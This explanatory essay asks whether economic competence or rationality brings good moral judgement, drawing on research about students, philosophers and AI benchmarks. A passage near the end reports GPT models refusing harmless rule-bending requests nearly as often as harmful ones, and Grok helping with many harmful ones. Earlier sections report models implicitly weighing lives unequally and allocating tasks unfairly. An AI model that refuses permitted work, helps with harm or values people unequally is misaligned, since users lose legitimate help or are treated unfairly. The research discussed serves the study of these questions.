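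The Yale students' choices were more consistent with maximising some utility function than the panel's were, so the students were more instrumentally rational on this test. They were also less fair-minded, in that they gave themselves more weight relative to the other person. Roughly four in five students leaned towards increasing the total payoff over equality, compared with about half the panel. These choices seem to reflect lasting preferences, because students who cared more about equality were more likely to take jobs with non-profit organisations later.

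Preferring a larger total to equality isn't necessarily a moral mistake, since utilitarians and prioritarians disagree about this, and the amounts were in dollars rather than welfare. Giving yourself extra weight is harder to defend as a good way to weigh people's welfare. The Yale students were more consistent than the panel but less impartial, which is some evidence against treating consistency as a sign of impartial judgement. They also differed from the panel in age, education and prospects, so the comparison doesn't show that consistency made them less fair.

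The economist's moral outlook may also affect the part of her advice that looks factual. In *The Moral Narratives of Economists*, Anthony Randazzo and Jonathan Haidt (2015) surveyed economists and reported that their moral views were related to their answers to apparently empirical questions about the economy. Fourcade cites this work in arguing that economists constantly make normative judgements but tend to brush aside the assumptions behind them. The survey can't show whether the moral or the empirical views came first. An economist who dislikes inequality may be readier to believe that redistribution does little harm to growth, or one who has found that it does little harm may become more willing to support it. If moral views do influence empirical ones, a council can't remove an economist's values from her advice just by asking her to stick to the facts.

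### Reflection and runaway trolleys

Psychologists have studied reflective thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people answer 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the total would be £1.20. The correct answer is 5p. A high score suggests that someone checks their first thoughts, which is one part of being instrumentally rational.

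The moral problems in these studies are usually sacrificial dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a large man off a bridge into its path. Joshua Greene proposed that an emotional reaction against harming the man leads most people to refuse, while slower reasoning about costs and benefits favours pushing him. In 2012 Greene, Joseph Paxton and Leo Ungar reported that people who scored higher on the reflection test approved of more sacrifices, as did people who had just taken it. Some readers concluded that careful thinkers are more utilitarian, which utilitarians could take as evidence for their theory.

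Bartels and Pizarro (2011), in *The mismeasure of morals*, gave about 200 undergraduates personality questionnaires and dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Those who approved of more sacrifices scored higher on psychopathic traits, on Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), and on a sense that life is meaningless. The students were not clinical psychopaths, but the result showed that someone may approve of killing one person to save five either out of concern for the five or because harming the one doesn't bother them much.

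A method called process dissociation separates these possibilities by adding dilemmas in which the harm would not produce the better result. For example, two people might each answer ten dilemmas of each kind.

| | Approves harm that saves more lives | Approves harm that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Carl | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Ruth and Carl look equally utilitarian on the usual dilemmas alone. Their score for attention to consequences is the difference between the two proportions, which is 0.7 for Ruth and 0.1 for Carl. The method also estimates how often a person rejects harm when consequences aren't deciding the answer. This second score is the share of life-saving harms the person rejects, divided by one minus the first score. Ruth gets 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67, and Carl gets 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. Ruth dislikes harming people but often accepts it when it saves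 lives, while Carl has little objection to harm.

Paul Conway and colleagues used this method in 2018 and replicated many of the links between sacrificial choices and antisocial traits, but found that the traits were associated with weaker objections to harm, not with more attention to consequences. In eight studies reported by Indrajeet Patil and colleagues in 2021, better or more deliberate reasoners paid more attention to consequences and objected to harm about as much as other people. Callousness therefore doesn't fully explain the link between reflection and sacrificial choices. But Nick Byrd and Conway found in 2019 that the pattern depends on the type of reasoning tested. People who did well on arithmetical puzzles like the bat and ball paid more attention to consequences, while those who did well on logical puzzles did so too but also objected more strongly to harm, so careful thinking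 doesn't seem to push people in only one moral direction.

People's answers to moral dilemmas may also be a poor guide to what they would do. In 2018 Dries Bostyn and colleagues told participants that five mice in a cage in front of them were about to receive a painful electric shock. Participants could press a button to shock a single mouse in another cage instead. (No mouse was actually shocked.) Of those who faced the real choice, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only imagined it said they would. People's answers to ordinary trolley problems didn't predict whether they pressed it.

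### Willingness to harm and concern for everyone

Even a perfect measure of how people respond to trolley problems would leave out most of what utilitarians care about. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good* (Kahane and colleagues, 2015) reports four studies comparing people's choices in such dilemmas with their other attitudes. People who more often approved of sacrificing some people to save others were more tolerant of clear wrongdoing in business, gave less to charity and identified less with humanity. They were no more likely than others to think that we should help distant strangers or make large personal sacrifices for them, even when the researchers spelled out the utilitarian reasons.

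In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018), Kahane and colleagues proposed measuring two attitudes separately. "Instrumental harm" is willingness to harm some people for a greater good. A typical question is whether it is permissible to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. "Impartial beneficence" is concern for everyone's welfare regardless of who they are, measured with questions such as whether you must sacrifice your own leg if that is the only way to save a stranger's life. Among ordinary people the two were only weakly related. Empathy tended to be higher in people who scored high on impartial beneficence and lower in those who scored high on instrumental harm.

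A consistent utilitarian should score high on both acceptance of harm and impartial concern, but impartial concern is more distinctive of the theory. Utilitarians accept harm only because they count everyone's welfare equally and sometimes find that the harm produces a larger total. Many people accept harm for other reasons. A general may accept civilian deaths for the sake of his own country, and an egoist will accept anyone else's death if it benefits him enough. Neither would give up a leg to save a stranger abroad. Some religious believers who aren't utilitarians would, so impartial concern isn't unique to the theory either. But someone who lacks it has rejected the reason utilitarians give for adding up welfare.

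Conway and his colleagues objected that "utilitarian judgement" had long meant only a judgement that favours the greater good, whatever the motive. They also found that philosophers who accept consequentialist theories were especially likely to endorse sacrifices, so the dilemmas have some connection with the theory. This is a good defence of using the dilemmas to study how people weigh harms, but a much weaker one of using them to choose someone to weigh people's welfare. That person's motives affect how she treats people whose interests are outweighed.

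In three experiments with 970 participants, published in 2019, Valerio Capraro, Jim Everett and Brian Earp encouraged some people to rely on intuition and others to deliberate. Those who relied on intuition were less willing to accept instrumental harm, but their impartial beneficence was no lower. So deliberation may help the executive overcome her reluctance to close a ward when the figures support it, without making her care more about the patients.

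### Why competence looks like good character

People often assume that competence and good character go together. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) asked nearly 4,000 people in Britain, across nine preregistered studies, what they would expect of a man called Tom or an AI system called OmegaAI. Several of the studies defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, which is close to instrumental rationality.

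In one of these studies, participants first rated either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, each described as having very low intelligence. They then imagined that a breakthrough, which for Tom was a pill, had made him or it superhumanly intelligent, and rated the agent again. On seven-point scales, ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for both. Moral competence meant the ability to understand moral norms, foresee good and bad outcomes and explain judgements. The increase could be reasonable, since a clever agent may well understand other people's norms better. But participants also expected the more intelligent agent to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Ratings of this moral motivation rose by 0.84 points for Tom and about 1.75 for OmegaAI, although nothing in the story had changed either one's goals.

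Myers and Everett asked another 365 people directly whether the increase in intelligence would change an agent's moral motivation, and these participants also expected it to rise. Participants were reacting to short stories and knew almost nothing about the agents except their intelligence, so they might rely on intelligence less if they could see how someone behaved. They thought Tom was better motivated after taking the pill, but also more dangerous. They trusted him no more than before, though their trust in OmegaAI rose considerably.

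People also infer competence from moral character. Myers and Everett cite Jennifer Stellar and Robb Willer (2018), who found that people judged those who had behaved immorally to be less competent, even while saying that moral character should be irrelevant to job performance. Councillors who have watched the executive rescue several firms may likewise credit her with a concern for patients that they have never seen her show.

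## Do AI systems that are better at economic tasks make better moral judgements?

AI systems offer a more direct test than economics students do of whether competence improves moral judgement. Researchers can test one system on office work, consistent choice and moral reasoning, repeat each test hundreds of times, and compare the results with those of a more capable system.

Most of the research concerns large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write their own. Their developers care a great deal about economic competence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that definition without giving any weight to anyone's welfare.

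In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test of AI models based on professional work in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, matching or beating the expert in just under half of the comparisons, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came second. By December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the expert in about 71% of comparisons.

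If the models that did best at paid work also did best on moral tests, this wouldn't prove that one skill produces the other, because developers train their models for both. But if those that did best at paid work did badly on moral tests, it would be hard to maintain that economic competence is enough for good moral judgement.

### Consistency without equality

Language models have done well on some tests of instrumental rationality. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models maximised utility better than people did in gambling games and budgeting tasks.

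Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for consistency across a much wider range of preferences in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They made models choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for a utility function that predicted their choices. Larger and more capable models had more coherent preferences, so a utility function fitted them better. But the functions also implied that some lives were worth more than others. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, saving one person in Japan was worth roughly as much as saving ten in the United States. If those figures are right, GPT-4o resembles the aristocrat who chose consistently but gave his servants' welfare very little weight.

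Forced choices may exaggerate the inequality, though. Suppose a model has to choose between saving one person in Japan and one in the United States, and can't answer that they matter equally. If a quirk of the wording leads it to pick Japan 60% of the time, the fitted utility function will give a Japanese life a higher value. Such quirks are common. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that very small changes to the answer labels could change the moral preferences that older models appeared to have.

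In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and his colleagues also doubt that the preferences are as coherent as Mazeika's team reported. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, each clearly better than the last. One set might run from saving one life to saving fifty. They then made models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. If a model chooses saving five lives over building a library 70% of the time, it should choose saving ten lives over building the library at least as often.

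The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this test. The base version of GLM 4.5 (2025), which hadn't yet been trained as an assistant, scored 10%. Lazar describes the score as the share of cases that broke the expected order, but the results make sense only if the score is the share that followed that order. When the researchers asked models to rank the versions of a statement against each other, they got the order right about 97% of the time. So the models could recognise which outcome was better, but they often failed to apply that judgement when comparing the outcomes with something else.

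A model may also be consistent only within one type of question. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study of two 2023 models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Each model answered consistently within a questionnaire about moral values and within another about particular cases, but the values it endorsed barely predicted its judgements about the cases.

### An AI mayor

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (October 2025), Shi, Ma and colleagues gave models a problem more like the council's. They told each of 20 models, all 2025 versions, to act as mayor of a small town and assign tasks to a team of 12. The team members were smaller language models of very different ability, and the tasks were maths problems and factual questions. Whoever received a task earned a commission, even if they failed at it. The mayor could then reassign the failed task.

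The instructions were to allocate work "fairly and efficiently". After each task, the mayor saw everyone's record, the team's output per unit of cost, and the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and is 0 when everyone has had the same number of tasks and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has had them all. The researchers scored each model by multiplying output per unit of cost by one minus the Gini coefficient.

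A smaller example shows how the score works. There are ten tasks, each can be attempted only once, and each attempt costs £1. Ann completes every task she gets, and Bob completes half of his.

| Tasks for Ann and Bob | Total tasks | Output per £1 | Equality (1 − Gini) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 8 and 2 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

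The real experiment had 63 sets of 50 tasks. Shi and colleagues compared the models with simple rules, including one that always chose the member with the fewest tasks so far and one that chose from those with the best records of output per cost.

| Who or what allocated the tasks | Equality | Output per cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Best record so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
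| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (March 2025), the top model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025), 13th | 0.525 | 48.20 | 24.20 |
| GPT-5-High (August 2025), 20th | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

The scores differ slightly from the products of the other two columns, presumably because they are averages over many runs. Random selection would have beaten 15 of the 20 models, and both simple rules in the table beat all 20. GPT-5-High, which is GPT-5 set to reason at length, came last.

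Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong "utilitarian" orientation, because the models put the group's productivity ahead of equality. But the experiment measures a member's welfare by the number of tasks they receive. As in the example with Ann and Bob, if nobody gets a second attempt, total welfare is the same however the mayor shares out the tasks. A utilitarian who accepted that measure would have no reason to prefer the best workers. If each extra task did a member less good than the one before, as extra money did on Canal Street, a utilitarian would share the tasks equally.

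The utilitarian label fits even less well when failed tasks can be attempted again. The mayor pays 50 commissions if every task succeeds first time, but 100 if every task fails once and somebody else then completes it. By the experiment's own measure, the failures double total welfare, so a utilitarian mayor would look for people who were likely to fail. The models favoured output instead. A utilitarian might do the same if the completed tasks benefited the rest of the town, but the experiment doesn't measure any such benefit.

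GPT-5-High had the lowest equality score of the 20 models and the second-lowest output per cost, little more than a third of what the best-record rule achieved. Its output per cost may have been low partly because it relied too much on team members' initial test results. The correlation between those results and the number of tasks a member received was 0.80 for GPT-5-High and 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3-0324. Continuing to assign people work because of good initial results, after they have done it badly, is a forecasting mistake.

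The score also depends on the researchers' moral choice to multiply equality by output. They told the models to consider both, but not how to combine them. The best-record rule is far ahead of the others on output alone, while the rule that favours whoever has had the fewest tasks is best on equality alone. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model judged badly by every reasonable standard, although GPT-5-High did poorly on both equality and output.

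Shi and colleagues measured general ability with a ranking based on which chatbot's answers people prefer. GDPval is more relevant to economic competence because it tests professional tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came first and second on GDPval in September 2025, and 13th and last as mayors. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, but skill at professional tasks didn't guarantee a good score as mayor.

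The models' priorities were also easy to change. When the researchers added a warning that an unfair mayor would risk dismissal, average equality rose by 0.08 among the ten models they tested this way, while output per cost fell by about 6. For Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), equality rose from 0.48 to 0.70. If one sentence in the instructions can change how much weight a model gives equality by this much, its allocations may reflect the instructions more than any settled view of what is fair.

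### Equal shares

Hosseini and Khanna tested four models from 2024 on smaller problems that an earlier study had given to people. In one, you divide three items and £5 between three people who value the items differently.

| | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | £45 | £30 | £25 |
| Bob | £35 | £40 | £25 |
| Cat | £50 | £5 | £45 |

If Ann gets the first item, Bob the second item and the £5, and Cat the third item, each person's share is worth £45 to them, for a total of £135. Giving Cat both the first and third items would raise the total to £140, but Ann would then have nothing except perhaps the £5.

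When asked for the fairest division, 55% of people proposed £45 each. GPT-4o did so in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never did. In another problem, about a third of people chose the perfectly equal division. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did.

Disagreeing with most people isn't always a moral mistake. In all the original problems except the one with the £5, where equal division wasted nothing, the people who chose the most equal division chose a worse outcome by the Pareto principle, for example because an item went to waste.

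The results changed when the models could choose from a list of possible divisions. GPT-4o then picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually picked it too. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B still hardly ever did. When the models had to work out a division themselves, they tended to hand out the items one at a time, each to whoever valued it most, which rarely produces equal shares.

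It seems that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recognise an equal division as fair but often failed to find one. Better problem-solving could therefore bring a model's answers closer to most people's without changing its values. It might not help with Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3 70B, which ignored the equal division even when it was listed as an option.

### Marking the reasoning

*MOREBENCH* (2025) marks a model's reasoning without requiring a particular conclusion. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show they care. A team of 53 moral philosophy specialists wrote at least 20 marking criteria for each dilemma. An answer might gain marks for identifying who would be affected or explaining a trade-off, and lose marks for recommending something harmful.

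The researchers applied the criteria mainly to the reasoning a model produces before it answers, or to a summary of it where the company doesn't publish the original. The 14 models they tested, all from 2025, met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other.

The models' moral scores correlated only weakly with their results on tests of mathematics, programming and expert knowledge, and with users' ratings of their conversation. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. With only 14 models, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The models were also all fairly capable, so the comparison can't reveal much about how moral judgement differs across a wider range of ability.

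In several families of models, the smallest version scored highest, perhaps because larger models can work things out without writing down every step. When the researchers adjusted the scores to reward brevity, the largest version scored highest in four of the five families. So whether more powerful models seem better or worse at moral reasoning also depends partly on how much credit they get for writing out their steps.

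Lazar thinks the results made the models look worse than they are. The best models scored between 60% and 70%, but he says those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do. *MOREBENCH* partly answers this. For 30 of the dilemmas, specialists wrote what they considered high-quality reasoning, in about 500 words, and scored 53% on average. A second group of specialists argued for the opposite conclusions and scored 55%. The best models may therefore have done at least as well as the specialists, although longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria.

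Lazar's colleagues also asked models to write the marking criteria, using the same instructions that the specialists had received. The models' criteria matched the specialists' by up to 89% under the benchmark's own scoring method. They were also less ambiguous, and when the researchers removed ambiguities from the specialists' criteria, the models' original scores improved. Lazar concludes that developers have solved, or can solve, the problem of reasoning about a single written case. He is assessing his own group's work, but the specialists' modest scores fit his conclusion.

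Even if a model scored perfectly, the council still wouldn't know how to divide the £40 million. The specialists who argued for opposite conclusions did equally well, so a model could write an excellent analysis in favour of the road and another in favour of the clinic.

A companion test measured how well models reason within a particular moral theory when told to use it. The models averaged about 65% for both utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, but 57% for Gauthier's theory. This skill is useful in an adviser because a council could ask for a utilitarian analysis and then one that gives priority to the worst off. The test doesn't show which theory a model would use if it weren't told.

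### Right answers and right reasons

A model can give acceptable moral answers without the skill they seem to show. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its answers are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it gives those answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Similarly, a student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam may do as well on it as one who understands the subject, but would probably do worse on a new exam.

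The distinction matters because language models are trained on so much text. The philosopher Joshua May, one of the co-authors, told UAB Reporter (2026) that this text already includes the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them. People may also be impressed by advice that merely sounds wise. Scientific American describes a study in which 900 people rated GPT-4o's moral advice above a newspaper columnist's, but their ratings can't show how the model produced its advice.

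May and his co-authors recommend new questions that can't have been in the models' training data, including some for which predicting what people want to hear gives the wrong answer. They also recommend changing the details of each question to check that the answer changes only when it should. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. The format matters too, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

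A council could test an AI adviser in this way before asking it about the road and the clinic.

| Change to the question | What a competent adviser should do |
|---|---|
| The clinic would prevent 5 deaths a year instead of 15 | Find the case for the clinic weaker |
| The council has promised the clinic to a particular district | Take the promise into account |
| The question mentions the clinic before the road | Give the same answer |
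| The council meets on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | Give the same answer |
| The council wants a written answer instead of a choice from a list | Give the same answer |

An adviser that passed many tests like these would probably be responding to the right features of the problem. One that had learned only which answers people usually like would probably fail some of them. The paper argues that evidence of competence is the best guide to how a model will behave in new situations, which matters if a hospital wants to use a model to allocate organs. It also notes that moral norms differ between cultures, so people may disagree about which changes ought to matter.

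Few studies have tested whether models can notice morally relevant facts on their own. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers and found that the vast majority used prepared cases that draw attention to those facts. Most of the papers focused on whether the model reached the expected verdict. An adviser at a real council meeting would have to notice a single morally important remark among hours of discussion about parking and the minutes of the last meeting.

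In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that six models did better than non-specialists on standard cases, but several did worse at picking out the morally important features once the cases included irrelevant detail. That experiment used only a dozen cases. Lazar reports that in a later one with 1,000 cases, irrelevant details and unrelated conversation no longer stopped the models from finding the important features. He allows that the new test may be too easy, although one very small model failed it badly. The people who wrote the cases had also already done much of the work of picking out what matters by reducing each situation to a few hundred words.

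May doesn't think current AI systems are morally competent, while Lazar thinks the best ones probably reason about morality better than the average person. They may disagree less than they seem to, because May wants evidence that models respond to the right reasons in unfamiliar cases, and Lazar accepts that models are still weakest at making their judgements about many different cases fit together.

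A model that passed all these tests might still not act on the reasons it identified. Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and says his group has mostly studied the ability. The amoralist professor could pass every test in the table, and so could the kind of machine that the orthogonality thesis allows.

In one study, Lazar and his colleagues collected requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone without the authority to make them, where helping would harm nobody. They also included requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. xAI's Grok helped with most of the harmless requests but also with many of the harmful ones. Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished between them better, though they too refused some requests they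 should have helped with. Lazar thinks the refusals come from how companies train their models to behave, not from a lack of ability. If so, a company could make its next model much better at paid work and still leave it unable to tell a bad rule from a good one.

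## When is it reasonable to accept someone else's moral verdict?

A councillor who can't decide between the road and the clinic might ask someone whose judgement she trusts and simply believe the answer. She would then be treating that person as a theoretical authority on a moral question. To do this sensibly, she needs some idea of what makes someone a good moral judge and a way to find one.

### Smith's spectator and Firth's observer

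Adam Smith, now better known as an economist, wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that we judge our own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. This spectator is his model of a good moral judge, someone who knows the circumstances and can share people's feelings but has no stake in the outcome. In Smith's example, a man who expects to lose his little finger tomorrow won't sleep tonight, though he would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet he would be horrified at the thought of sacrificing all those people to save his finger. Smith thought this was because the imagined spectator reminds him that he is only one person among many.

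In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a more demanding judge, the ideal observer. On his theory, an act is right if this observer would approve of it. The observer has five qualities, and the executive's career has tested for some of them much better than others.

| Firth's quality | What it would take in the budget case | What the executive's career shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | Knowing everything the road and the clinic would do | She forecasts well in business |
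| Able to imagine every experience | Knowing what it is like to be each patient and each commuter | Very little |
| Disinterested | Favouring nobody | Very little, since her job was to favour the owners |
| Dispassionate | Ignoring an old quarrel with the clinic's director | She stays calm when money is at stake |
| Consistent | Treating similar cases alike | She pursued profit consistently |

Even all five qualities wouldn't guarantee good verdicts. A sadist who enjoyed everyone's pain equally could know all the facts, imagine every agony, favour nobody, stay calm and never contradict himself. Firth ruled him out by adding that the observer is otherwise a normal person, so the theory relies heavily on ordinary human sympathy. Richard Brandt and other critics also asked whether two ideal observers might disagree. It seems they might, since the utilitarian and the prioritarian reached different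 verdicts despite agreeing on every fact about people's welfare.

### Do moral philosophers judge better?

In 1972 Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers probably have an advantage over other people on moral questions, because their training helps them spot bad arguments, they understand moral concepts, and they can spend whole days on a problem. He later published criteria for moral experts that also included knowing the main ethical theories and the relevant facts.

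The philosopher Sarah McGrath told the podcast hosts Pierson and Gibert, in *Sarah McGrath*, that undergraduates who had paid attention in an introductory course would meet Singer's criteria. Professors who far exceed those criteria still disagree about all kinds of moral questions, so some of them must be wrong. This is a good reason not to treat any one philosopher's verdict as final. But a group's members can disagree a lot and still be right somewhat more often than everyone else, which is all Singer claimed in 1972.

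If studying ethics improves people's judgement, it might also improve their behaviour. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) combined 17 measures comparing ethicists with other philosophers, including whether they voted, answered emails that seemed to come from students, paid their conference fees and took their rubbish with them. With the measures weighted equally, ethicists fell short of the relevant norm 30.1% of the time and the other philosophers 31.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the norms are minor or disputed, though, and the researchers point out that they didn't study behaviour such as how gently ethicists talk to their children.

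Several measures came from the same researchers' survey of professors in five American states, described in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011). The respondents were 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors of other subjects.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought it morally bad to eat mammals regularly | 60% | 45% | 19% |
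| Ate a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |

The ethicists had stricter views about eating meat than the other groups, but there was no reliable difference in what they had eaten. They may also have overstated how much they gave to charity. The researchers promised half of the professors a $10 donation to charity for completing the survey. This raised the response rate from 59% to 67% among the other philosophers, who reported giving the least, but the rate among ethicists was 59% with or without the promise. A later survey in German-speaking countries had similar results overall, except that the ethicists there were more likely to be vegetarian.

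These studies are weak evidence about ethicists' judgement, because people often fail to do what they correctly believe they should. McGrath compares the ethicists to doctors who smoke outside the hospital. Their smoking doesn't make us doubt what they know about lungs.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) also tested philosophers' verdicts directly, in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*. They gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral problems in different orders. One pair described pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people, and switching the trolley onto a side track where it would kill one person instead. People who saw the push first were more likely to judge the two acts alike, and the order influenced philosophers about as much as it did the other groups.

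Suppose 60% of a group judge the two acts alike when the push comes first, and 40% do so when it comes second. Then at least a fifth of the group would have answered differently if they had seen the problems in the opposite order. Unless the order matters morally, those people must give a wrong answer in at least one order.

Philosophers who know the trolley problem well, or who stop to think, might make steadier judgments. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made that half wait 15 seconds before answering.

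They also varied the wording of a problem about a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Some participants instead read that 600 would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome. Earlier research had found that people tend to choose the certain result when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

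The wording and order of the problems influenced the philosophers at least as much as the comparison group. The effects were no smaller among people who had time to reflect, already had a stable opinion, or claimed expertise on those problems. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite evidence that philosophers do unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, so being good at checking first thoughts doesn't seem to be enough to prevent these errors.

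The results weaken what Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the "expertise defence", the reply that experiments on laypeople reveal little about trained philosophers. They don't show that philosophers have no advantage, because the problems are deliberately difficult, and someone who is as easily swayed as other people on trolley cases might still be better at noticing that a budget breaks a promise. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training contributes to it, though they have a stake in the question.

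### The credentials problem

Even if some people are excellent moral judges, the councillor still has to identify them. She can check a trader's profits and whether an engineer's bridges stay up without understanding markets or steel. But when Singer, a utilitarian, disagrees with Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, the councillor has no comparable results to check. As McGrath told Pierson and Gibert, we have to use our own moral judgement to decide which of them is more reliable, so the check isn't independent.

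The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls this the credentials problem. Anyone who can reliably tell good moral advice from bad hardly needs it, so the people who need advice are the ones who can't reliably judge it. Someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find a good guide by noticing who reaches their destination, but someone with terrible moral judgement will probably choose an adviser who shares his mistakes. Cholbi also argues, in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018), that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If so, the councillor would need some idea of which theory that is before she could recognise an expert.

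The credentials problem may help explain why the council is drawn to the executive. Her profits are on public record, but nobody can produce a similar record for fairness, so a council that wants evidence may settle for her record of profits.

### A puzzle for moral realists

In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath used doubts about moral experts to raise a problem for realists, who believe in moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* sets out the puzzle in three premises:

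1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, it shouldn't seem suspicious to defer to them.
3. It does seem suspicious.

If all three claims are true, moral realism is false. Nobody minds if Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia because a geographer told him so. But suppose John slaps a colleague at a seminar, and his only defence is that Stephanie told him it was permissible in this situation. Most people would find this very odd, and a natural explanation is that morality, unlike geography, has no facts for Stephanie to know.

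*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests instead that John's deference seems odd because he is deferring to an equal. He is as well informed as Stephanie and as capable of thinking about slapping. Deferring to an equal seems odd on other subjects too. Someone looking out of a window has no need to ask the person looking out beside them whether it is raining. The paper also argues that the puzzle isn't only about realism, since some philosophers who reject realism, including Korsgaard, still think moral questions have objective answers.

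McGrath presented the puzzle as formidable but not decisive. She thinks moral deference is no more problematic in principle than deference about science, but that it is especially difficult in practice because we lack an independent check. If every moral theorist came to agree after some breakthrough, we might think we could tell who the experts were. The council has this practical problem whether or not there is a true answer about the road and the clinic.

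### Checks a layperson could use

The councillor can partly check an adviser's moral judgement by looking at their past disagreements. Suppose she and her sister have disagreed about 20 moral questions, and on 15 of them she later came to share her sister's view after more thought or experience. McGrath suggests that a record like this can make it reasonable to expect the sister to be right the next time they disagree. The record is stronger evidence if the councillor changed her mind because of things that happened to her than if her sister is just good at winning arguments.

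Historical track records might work similarly. Bentham took animal suffering seriously and Mill defended women's rights, long before most people did either. McGrath accepts that being ahead of their time on such issues counts in utilitarians' favour, though she would want to compare their record with that of Kantians and others. We also have to judge the record by our current moral views, which could be wrong in ways that only later generations will notice.

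The councillor could also check an adviser's arguments. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, distinguishes two kinds of moral expert. Strong experts know the correct moral position and what follows from it, while weak experts know which positions might be correct and what follows from each. He thinks moral philosophers are well placed to be weak experts. For example, a philosopher could use speed limits to test the councillor's belief that no number of small delays can outweigh a death. She can follow the reasoning without taking anything on trust. She might then give up the belief or accept much lower limits, and a weak expert can't tell her which to do.

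Checking advisers for contradictions would rule out some bad ones but not a consistent sadist. A test of easy moral cases would catch him. If an adviser thinks it is fine to torture children for fun, the councillor has every reason to ignore his views on clinics. People who work on moral problems agree about a good deal. Harvard Medical School's *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* notes that hospital ethicists agree, for instance, that patients capable of deciding for themselves may refuse any treatment, and it denies that an ethicist's competence depends on which moral theory is correct.

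Easy cases are less helpful for choosing between decent advisers. Someone who maximises total welfare and someone who gives priority to the worst off could both get a hundred easy cases right and still disagree about the road and the clinic, which is the hard case the councillor wants help with.

### Borrowing facts or borrowing values

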